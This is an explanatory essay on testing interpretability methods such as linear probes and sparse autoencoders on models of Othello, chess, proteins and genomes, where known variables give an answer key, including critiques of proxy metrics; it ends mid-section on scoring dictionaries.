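# Testing interpretability methods on games, proteins and genomes before trusting them on language models

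## Why interpretability methods need cases with known answers

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes about its input, where it stores the result, and how the result affects the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering. Researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does, and check the proposal. Checking is the difficult step. When applied to a language model (a network that predicts text), a method typically produces a plausible explanation, such as that one part responds to legal terms and another to place names, but nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with.

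Plausible explanations of what part of a network does are also easy to produce. A common method is to collect the inputs that activate the part most strongly and look for a theme. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people find convincing themes this way even for parts chosen at random. In one case they cite, annotators gave the same parts of the language model BERT quite different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

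One response is to try the methods first on networks whose subject matter people know in detail, such as models that predict moves in Othello and chess, or that learn from proteins, genes and DNA. Researchers can compute or look up many facts about these inputs without using the model, for example whether a knight stands on f3. These facts are called *known variables*, and their recorded values are called *labels*. Researchers can check a method's results against the labels to see where it is wrong.

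### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the *activation*, for each position in the input, such as a word fragment or a character in a list of chess moves. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, that space has 2,304 dimensions.

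The individual numbers, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look at directions in the activation space instead. Their working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to an arrow in a particular direction, that concepts combine by adding their arrows, and that a longer arrow means the concept is more strongly present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of arrows for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

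A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for a great many more that are nearly so. *Superposition* is the idea that networks exploit this and represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, by directions that overlap slightly. In symbols,

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j v_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where $x$ is the activation, the $v_j$ are the concept directions, and the strengths $a_j$ are zero for all but a few concepts at any moment. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present together. All this remains a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues report that its strong form, on which every concept is a direction, is false for some models. And Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that one class of ordinary neurons describes a language model's activations as sparsely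 as the learned directions discussed below, so the case for abandoning neurons is weaker than it looked.

If a researcher already knows what to look for, the simplest tool is a *linear probe*. For example, she collects a network's activations from many chess positions, labels each one by whether a knight is on f3, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the knight is there and negative otherwise. A probe can only find what someone thought to label. It also detects only correlation, so an accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation but not whether the network uses it.

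A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set, in the hope that those vectors turn out to be the $v_j$. The standard version, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write it, has an encoder and a decoder:

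$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b_d$ from the activation, multiplies by a matrix $W_e$, adds another constant $b_e$, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The output $f(x)$ is a long list of strengths, most of them zero. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_d$ are the learned vectors, and the whole set is the *dictionary*. One entry of the dictionary, together with its strength, is a *feature*. The decoder multiplies each vector by its strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. A typical one for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, 32 for each dimension.

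Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 \,\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy (Karvonen and colleagues leave it unsquared). The second is a penalty on the sum of all feature strengths, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. The columns of $W_d$ are fixed at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling every vector. Newer designs often drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the *k* strongest for each activation, and BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per activation across a batch.

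The loss has no term for meaning or for what the network computes, so it is an extra assumption that the sparse description with the lowest loss also identifies the network's own concepts. This assumption needs a test.

### The scores that stand in for an answer key

For language models, researchers have had to rely on proxy metrics. Two of these are *L0*, the average number of features active on an input, and a measure of how well the reconstruction matches the original. Researchers usually plot one against the other and prefer the SAE that reconstructs better at the same L0.

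Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that ranking SAEs by reconstruction error can select the wrong dictionary. They made artificial activations from 50 chosen directions, with 11 active at a time on average, and then allowed an SAE only 5 active features. Under that limit, a correct dictionary has to leave out about half of the active directions. A dictionary loses less if each feature also includes a little of the other directions that tend to occur with its own. The trained SAE, which had blended features of this kind, had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the true directions, so ranking by reconstruction would reject the correct one. In a smaller experiment, they started training from the correct solution with L0, the number of active features, set slightly too low, and training moved away from that solution. They believe that most SAEs in common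 use have too low an L0, but the evidence for this in real language models is indirect, since nobody knows how many concepts are truly active.

An SAE with the right L0 can still miss most of the directions that make up the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, added about 20 of them together for each artificial activation, and trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variation in the activations, which would normally pass for reasonable. One of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some directions were far rarer than others, as in practice, all four kinds explained about 71% of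 the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The artificial directions occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts, but it is hard to see why that would raise the scores.

Another substitute, *loss recovered*, measures the damage to the network's own predictions. Researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and compare:

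$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_*$ is the loss with the reconstruction put in, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction did not increase the loss. Comparing against zero inflates the score, because a model predicts very badly when a whole layer's activations are set to zero. Suppose the normal loss is 3, the loss at zero is 10, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.35. The score is 95%, but in a language model an increase of 0.35 can cancel the improvement from a large amount of training. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

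Loss recovered also applies to the sum of the feature vectors, and many different sets of vectors can add up to nearly the same activation. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features on a chess model and found them equally good by L0 and loss recovered. The larger SAEs scored better only when the researchers compared the features with the actual positions on the board.

The next step is to work out what the features mean. People can read the inputs that activate a feature, but dictionaries have far too many features for that, so language models now do most of this work. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. A second copy of the model gets the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and judges which ones do. The feature's score is the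 share of texts it classifies correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a score of this kind as evidence that a new network design is interpretable (0.866, against 0.565 for a conventional network).

A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the network uses the feature. As a control, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose dictionary vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.88 for descriptions, almost as high as the 0.90 for unrestricted SAEs. The restriction still leaves a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions, because a vector of length one can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and have a component of length 0.6 in a direction learned in training. A stricter control, with the encoder fixed at random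 values, did much worse, though about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the scores and not as a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained SAEs on the randomised models. In the larger models, the description scores were close to those for the trained originals, although a model with random weights has learned nothing. The standard score barely reflected a real difference in the kinds of features the SAEs found. Features from random models mostly responded to a single word or word fragment, while those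 from trained models grew more varied in later layers.

Scores also depend on which texts the test uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first applications of SAEs to language models, reports that scores dropped significantly when the test used only randomly selected passages and left out those that activated the feature most strongly, though SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. A description based on a feature's strongest activations may therefore fit its weaker ones poorly.

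### A microprocessor and some saliency maps

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is one of the best demonstrations of it. Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the chip family behind the Apple I and the Atari game console, as if it were an animal. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

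Jonas and Kording began by removing transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. The rest affected some games and not others, and a few were essential to a single game. Even a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs carries out a simple operation such as addition, not one specific to that game, so knowing which games need a transistor reveals little about what it does. They then measured tuning curves, the standard way to describe what a brain cell responds to. Some transistors responded strongly and regularly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the examples they show had a direct role in setting it. An analysis of which regions of the chip influence which others (Granger causality) got some connections right but missed others, including the obvious influence of the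 accumulator on the registers.

The last analysis is the most similar to an SAE. Jonas and Kording broke the activity of all the transistors down into six components that add together, and compared these with 25 signals they knew to exist in the chip. Several matched well, including the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The analysis therefore succeeded at finding known variables, but it brought them no closer to understanding the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions that makes the chip a computer. They concluded that researchers should first show that such methods work on artificial systems with a known ground truth.

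Jonas and Kording grant that a chip is nothing like a brain, and that starting up a game is a poor experiment because it exercises everything at once. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains.

A comparable episode in machine learning involved *saliency maps*, pictures meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, to see how the maps changed. A map that explains what a network has learned should degrade as the learned weights are replaced. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple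 filter that involves no learning. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM did change. Other methods, including Integrated Gradients, fell in between. Someone judging their maps by eye would have noticed nothing wrong, because the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after much of the network had been randomised, even though the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the decision, had become meaningless.

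A second test in the same study used a network trained on scrambled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

These checks have their own weakness, which is that the outcome depends on the data as well as the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed when tested on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. The revised test is informative because the experimenters had arranged in advance what the right map should highlight. Randomisation can expose a method that ignores the network, but a method can pass and still misdescribe the network. Detecting that error requires a case where the correct explanation is already known.

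### Where an answer key might come from

Karvonen and colleagues proposed testing SAEs on models trained on board games. They noted that earlier tests used either artificial data, which has known answers but doesn't resemble a real model, or natural language, which is realistic but has no answer key. Models trained on game records fall between the two. Their chess model was trained on 16 million human games, given only as lists of moves, without the board or the rules. It proposes a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces. A short program can work out exactly where the pieces are. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 yes-or-no variables, and tactics such as pins and forks add more. Karvonen and colleagues could then measure how many of these variables have a matching feature (*coverage*) and how much of the position can be recovered from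 all the features together (*board reconstruction*). They acknowledge that the list of variables reflects what they thought worth including.

The argument for biology is more recent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, a 2026 post, describes a catalogue of SAE features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Its author argues that researchers who find a circuit in a language model often have no external reality to compare it with, whereas they can check a circuit in a cell model against decades of molecular biology, including databases of pathways, maps of gene regulation and large experiments that switch genes off.

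That is a strong claim, and "ground truth" means two different things here. The position of a knight follows from the rules and is never in doubt. A pathway database records what biologists have found so far, so a missing entry may only mean that nobody has looked. The post warns that researchers who study only the features with a database match will keep rediscovering textbook biology, while some of the most influential features in the model have no match.

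*Understanding deep learning isn't a leaderboard sport*, a short essay that draws on the microprocessor study, argues that interpretability lacks a benchmark for weeding out bad ideas. A commenter suggested creating one by requiring methods to work on systems with known answers. The essay's author welcomed the research but doubted that anyone could trust such a benchmark enough to optimize for its score without the usual scientific care.

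### True, represented, used

Some of that doubt comes from the fact that "the known answer" can mean three things.

A label records only whether a variable is true of the world, such as whether a knight stands on f3. That fact does not depend on the model.

The model may not *represent* the variable, which would mean that its activations don't carry the information in a form someone could read off. For example, a DNA model may never have learned about a kind of genetic element that biologists have documented well, in which case an SAE with no feature for that element hasn't missed anything. A successful readout can also mislead. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a probe that had picked up only the move number would correctly predict what is on most squares.

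The model does not necessarily use what it represents. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. For example, one could estimate screen brightness from the activity of the transistors that followed it, but they had no direct part in producing it. Researchers can test whether the model uses a representation by changing the activation so that it indicates an empty f3 and seeing whether the model stops proposing moves for that knight.

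Scoring an interpretability method against labels can penalise it for correctly describing a model's error. Suppose a chess model represents a bishop on the wrong square and proposes an illegal move as a result. A feature that accurately shows where the model places the bishop will disagree with the label, and the score will count this as the feature's mistake. If the model plays legal moves 99.8% of the time, such errors should have little effect on scores for the pieces that determine which moves are legal. Models of proteins or gene activity have no comparable legal-move rate, so the size of the effect is much harder to estimate.

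## Choosing a domain and checking that the model holds the known variable

Board games, proteins, DNA and single cells are not equally good domains for testing interpretability methods, and four criteria matter in choosing between them. The labels should be exact, so that a disagreement between a method and a label counts against the method. The list of variables should be close to complete, because a feature that matches nothing on a short list may still describe something real. There should be good evidence that the model represents the variables. The training data should be natural, since the methods are meant for language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

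| Domain | Exactness of the labels | Completeness of the list | Evidence that models represent the variables | Naturalness of the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Exact: a short program computes them from the moves | Complete for the position, open-ended for tactics and strategy | Strong for the position: probes read it, and edits to it change the predicted moves | Random legal games (Othello) or games between people (chess) |
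| Proteins | Good where experiments support them; many database entries are inferred from related proteins | Partial: many proteins have few annotations | Good for structure and some functional sites, uneven elsewhere | Natural sequences |
| DNA | Good for the protein-coding parts of genes, less certain for regulatory elements | Partial: the function of much non-coding DNA is unknown | Varies with the kind of element and the model | Natural genomes |
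| Single-cell gene expression | Approximate: databases pool findings from many cell types and conditions | Partial, with a bias towards well-studied genes | The least settled of the five | Measurements from real cells |
| Synthetic data | Exact by construction | Complete | Certain if the activations themselves are artificial; otherwise it needs checking | Little or none |

No domain does well on all four criteria. Proteins and genomes have the most natural training but the least certain labels, and chess is more natural than Othello.

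Evidence that one trained model represents a variable doesn't establish that other models in the same domain do, so researchers have to collect it again for each model they use. Before they blame an SAE for missing a variable, they should use a probe to confirm that the model represents it, and edit the activation to confirm that the model uses it. The same probe should do much worse on a model with random weights, which would show that the information comes from training. Researchers have done this check most thoroughly on Othello.

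### Reading and editing the Othello board

The idea of using a game for this purpose came from work on chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess because the exact board state is always known, and used simple prompts to test how well the models tracked it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose the simpler game of Othello and looked for a representation of the board inside the model.

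In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares some distance away, and the colours on the board cannot be computed as a weighted sum of the moves.

Li and colleagues trained a network with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was only a list of moves, each one of 60 symbols (no move can be played on the four centre squares, which are full from the start). Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, they trained another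 copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate only rose to 0.02%.

A model can make legal moves at a high rate without tracking the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Random moves are legal much less often in Othello, but the example shows why Li and colleagues also examined the activations.

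They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Even at the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for a model with random weights. They then tried a probe with one hidden layer,

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the activation and the output is a probability for each of the three states. Its error fell to 1.7% at layer 7. A probe this flexible might in principle work out the board itself from traces of the moves, which even a random network preserves. But on the random-weights model the same kind of probe still got more than 25% wrong, so most of the improvement came from what the model had learned.

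The next step was to edit the board. If square E6 holds a white disc, the aim is to change the activation so that the probe reads black there, and then see whether the predicted moves change to match. Li and colleagues did this by gradient descent on the activation, with the probe held fixed:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p(x),\,B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board with the changed square, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers also draw on unedited information and can undo a single change. They then took the model's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared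 with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't easily explain that result, since no game in the training data contained such a board.

### The experimenter's coding and the model's

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "theirs" for the opponent's. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% of squares to 99.6%.

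A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, and let $u_s$ be $+1$ if the disc on square $s$ is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "theirs". The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c_s = t \cdot u_s.$$

A linear probe can add $t$ and $u_s$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the activation contains both. The 75% accuracy fits this explanation, because about 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, and a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. The non-linear probe succeeded because its hidden layer could do the multiplication. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% accuracy with the same relabelling, and also reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello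 model.

With the right coding, an edit no longer needs gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new state to the activation at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and removing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

The black and white labels were exact, but they were the wrong labels to score features against. Suppose an SAE had a perfect feature for "the disc on D4 is mine". Scored against "there is a black disc on D4", this feature would be wrong about half the times it was active and would miss about half of the black discs. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". As the Othello case shows, a non-linear probe that does far better than a linear one may be a sign that the variable needs a different coding.

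The list of variables can also be too short. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for whether a disc had just been flipped, which depends on the last move, not the current position. Subtracting this direction made the model predict moves as if the disc had not been flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. An SAE feature for flipped discs would be a correct finding, but it would match nothing on a list of only the 64 squares.

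More recent work asks whether the squares are even the right units. A linear description of the board has 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each square, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds them from shared parts. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state ("mine", "theirs" or empty), along with a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix $B$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

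$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, this probe was 99% accurate and needed only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Linear probes compressed to the same size by truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, were only 85% accurate, so the saving depends on the split into squares and states. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board, far more than for probes trained on artificial encodings. Edits made through this probe worked about as well as edits made through the linear probes.

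Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself computes with such products. If it does, an SAE couldn't reveal this, because an SAE can only add vectors together. At best, it could have a separate feature for each of the 192 combinations. It could then get a perfect score for the squares and still leave out how they are related.

One model can also encode the same kind of board in two ways. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a model on a mixture of standard Othello and a version with the names of the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two games were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. The best rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random sets of directions. They also fitted a rotation to the activations. Applying it during a standard game, at any layer but the last, made the model predict the corresponding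 moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly. When they instead mixed standard Othello with games that have different rules, a probe trained on one game could edit the model's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own probe.

### Chess models and human games

Random Othello games have no strategy, and few people would call them natural data. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two versions of the chess model introduced earlier on its 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read the games one character at a time, in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, which is the figure usually quoted for this work. The 8-layer model, which has the same architecture as the Othello model, reached 99.6%. Karvonen checked a sample of 100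 games and found that by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data, so the models were not replaying memorised games.

Karvonen's probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, again coded as "mine" and "theirs". They were right for 99.6% of squares in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one. Probes on models with random weights were right for about 75%, which shows that much of a chess position can be predicted without tracking it, so an accuracy of 80% would have been very weak evidence that a model tracks the board.

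To test whether the models use the board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. If the edit works, the model should choose moves that are legal without the piece. Only 41% of the unedited models' moves were legal on the changed board, mostly because they kept moving the deleted piece. After the edit, 92% of the larger model's moves and 90% of the smaller model's were legal. This result is weaker than the Othello one, and the edits had side effects. For example, deleting a pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct. The edit itself probably explains part of the shortfall, since choosing its strength separately for each position could raise the figure to about 98%.

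The chess models had also learned about player skill, which is not shown on the board. In the larger model, a probe could tell games by weaker players (rated below 1550) from games by stronger ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for random weights. Karvonen then had the larger model play the chess program Stockfish, at its lowest level, from positions reached by 20 random moves. The model won 16.7% of the points, and adding a direction for high skill raised this to 43.2%. One explanation is that random moves look like weak play, so the model continues the game by playing weakly.

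Strategic concepts are harder to list than positions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and measured how well probes could read each concept at different layers and stages of training. AlphaZero receives the board as input and has the rules built in, so the study is evidence about concepts such as king safety, not about tracking a position from a list of moves. Karvonen and colleagues later drew on this study to choose the strategic variables for their SAE tests.

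### The same board after different openings

Different openings in Othello can lead to the same position with the same player to move. The legal continuations are then identical, so a model that relies on the board should allow the same ones after either opening. Vafa and colleagues test this by picking two sequences of moves that reach the same position and looking for continuations that the model accepts after one but rejects after the other. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its moves more than a minimum probability, which was 1% in their main experiments. In a second test, they take two different positions, find continuations that are legal in only one of them, and measure how many of these the model accepts in that position and rejects in the other.

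Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two models from Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They also tested whether the models could play on after "detours", which replaced some of a model's chosen moves with random legal ones. The first two rows of the table come from Li and colleagues and the rest from Vafa and colleagues.

| Measure | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
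|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares misread by the best non-linear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Same position treated alike (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Different positions told apart (recall, 1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games still legal with 10% random detours | 97% | 5% |

The championship model does several times worse than the other model in the first two rows, so those rows don't really support the claim by Vafa and colleagues that the two perform similarly on the older measures. But nobody who saw a probe read more than 90% of squares correctly would have expected the model to score zero on the same-position test.

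The score of zero is weaker evidence of a flawed board representation than it seems. A pair of openings counts as a failure if the model accepts even one continuation after one opening but not after the other. A model that predicts human moves can also benefit from using more than the board position, because earlier moves reveal something about the players, as the chess models' estimates of skill show. Even a model that represents the board perfectly could therefore give a move a probability above 1% after one opening and below 1% after the other.

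The detour results are harder to explain by the players' skill, because an illegal move is a bad prediction whatever the model estimates that skill to be. When just 1% of moves were replaced, only 66% of the championship model's games were legal. The same study also gives a reason not to rely on probes alone. In a model trained on random routes through Manhattan, a probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy, but the model scored only 0.50 when different routes led to the same place.

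The board is therefore not a fair standard for judging SAEs trained on the championship model. An SAE could fail to find a square because the model itself no longer tracked it. The random-game model passes both tests almost perfectly, which strengthens the case for using the board as the standard with that model. Karvonen and colleagues ran their SAE tests on the random-game model, so this criticism does not apply to their Othello results.

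Karvonen suspects the championship model had too little data. Li and colleagues had about 140,000 championship games, and the chess models had more than a hundred times as many human games. The success of the chess probes and edits fits this explanation, but chess is a different game, and Vafa and colleagues did not run their tests on the chess models. The 99.6% probe accuracy can't settle the matter, given the Manhattan result.

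Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the original finding in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' representations to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar board features, so the board representation is unlikely to be peculiar to one network. These results don't test whether a model makes the same predictions when different openings reach the same position.

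*MetaOthello* has a cleaner example of a model that lacks an exactly known variable. Chawla and colleagues trained a model on standard Othello mixed with a variant in which captured discs disappear and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Some sequences of moves are legal in both games but produce different boards. Of 20 million random games of the variant, only about 19 would still be legal in both after ten moves, and at most one beyond the twelfth. On longer sequences that are legal in both, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%. A program can compute both boards exactly, but the model rarely needed the variant's board for such sequences in training. When the variant was more similar to standard Othello, and sequences stayed legal in both games for much longer, the model kept track of both boards.

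A probe should be tested on the same kind of input as the SAE, because high accuracy on typical games doesn't carry over to positions that almost never appeared in training.

### A board computed by local rules

Even when the model clearly holds the board state, it may not compute it the way a person would. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) give their best guess that the random-game model works out the board using many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single general algorithm. One such rule might mark B4 and C4 as captured if the last move was A4 and both squares are occupied. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarise one of the findings as a neuron in an early layer that activates after a capturing move and updates the squares of the captured discs.

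The local rules leave the claim about the board mostly intact, because their output is the same board that the probes read and the edits change. But they undermine the assumption that the rules of Othello correctly explain the model's *computation*. A method that reported a single capturing rule for every line on the board, as a person would state it, would probably be wrong about the model. An SAE feature for "A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied" could accurately describe one step in the model and still match no square on the list.

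A commenter on the post replied that a collection of local rules may be close to the best solution available to a network of this design. A person updates the board after each move, but a network with eight layers can't carry out sixty updates one after another. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as there are moves in a game. The network has to work out the whole position in a few parallel steps, and a large set of special cases is a reasonable way to do that. So the local rules aren't by themselves evidence that the network's representation of the board is unreliable.

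Simple rules that don't need the full board may matter more towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which probes first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer at which the model's predicted moves are first all correct. From around move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly so as the game went on. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule can often find the moves. The probes also became less accurate late in the game, and Cao and colleagues found that the probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58. The model still uses the board late in the game, since edits to its internal board after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. But an SAE score averaged over whole games includes late positions in which the model's own board is less accurate,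 so these positions are worth scoring separately.

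## Scoring a sparse dictionary against known variables

Once probes and edits have shown that a model represents a variable, researchers can check whether an SAE trained on the same activations has recovered it. SAE features are unlabeled, so researchers must first decide what counts as a match between a feature and a variable. Depending on the rule they choose, the same five features can score 0.33 or 0.99 for the same knight.

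### Coverage and board reconstruction

A variable such as "a knight stands on f3" is true or false, while a feature has a strength. Karvonen and colleagues turn the strength into a yes or no by comparing it with the largest value the feature reaches in a big sample of activations. Feature $i$ counts as on when

$$f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max},$$

where $t$ is one of ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. At $t = 0$, any activity counts. The feature then works as a detector, and three numbers describe how good it is. Let $TP$ be the number of positions where the feature is on and the variable is true, $FP$ the number where it is on and the variable is false, and $FN$ the number where it is off although the variable is true. Then

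$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which keeps it close to the lower of the two. A feature with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18. F1 also ignores the positions where the feature is correctly off. This is sensible for chess because a given piece is absent from a given square nearly all the time, so a detector that never fired would have high accuracy.

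*Coverage* takes each variable $g$ on a list $G$, finds the feature and threshold with the highest F1 for it, and averages these best scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g).$$

A score of 1 means that every variable has one feature that detects it perfectly.

*Board reconstruction* pools the features. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues find all the pairs of features and variables for which the feature's precision is at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a variable is true whenever any of its high-precision features is on. This gives a predicted board for each position, and they compute its F1 against the real board, leaving out empty squares. The final score is the average over positions:

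$$\text{reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_t F_1\big(\hat{b}_t(x),\, b(x)\big).$$
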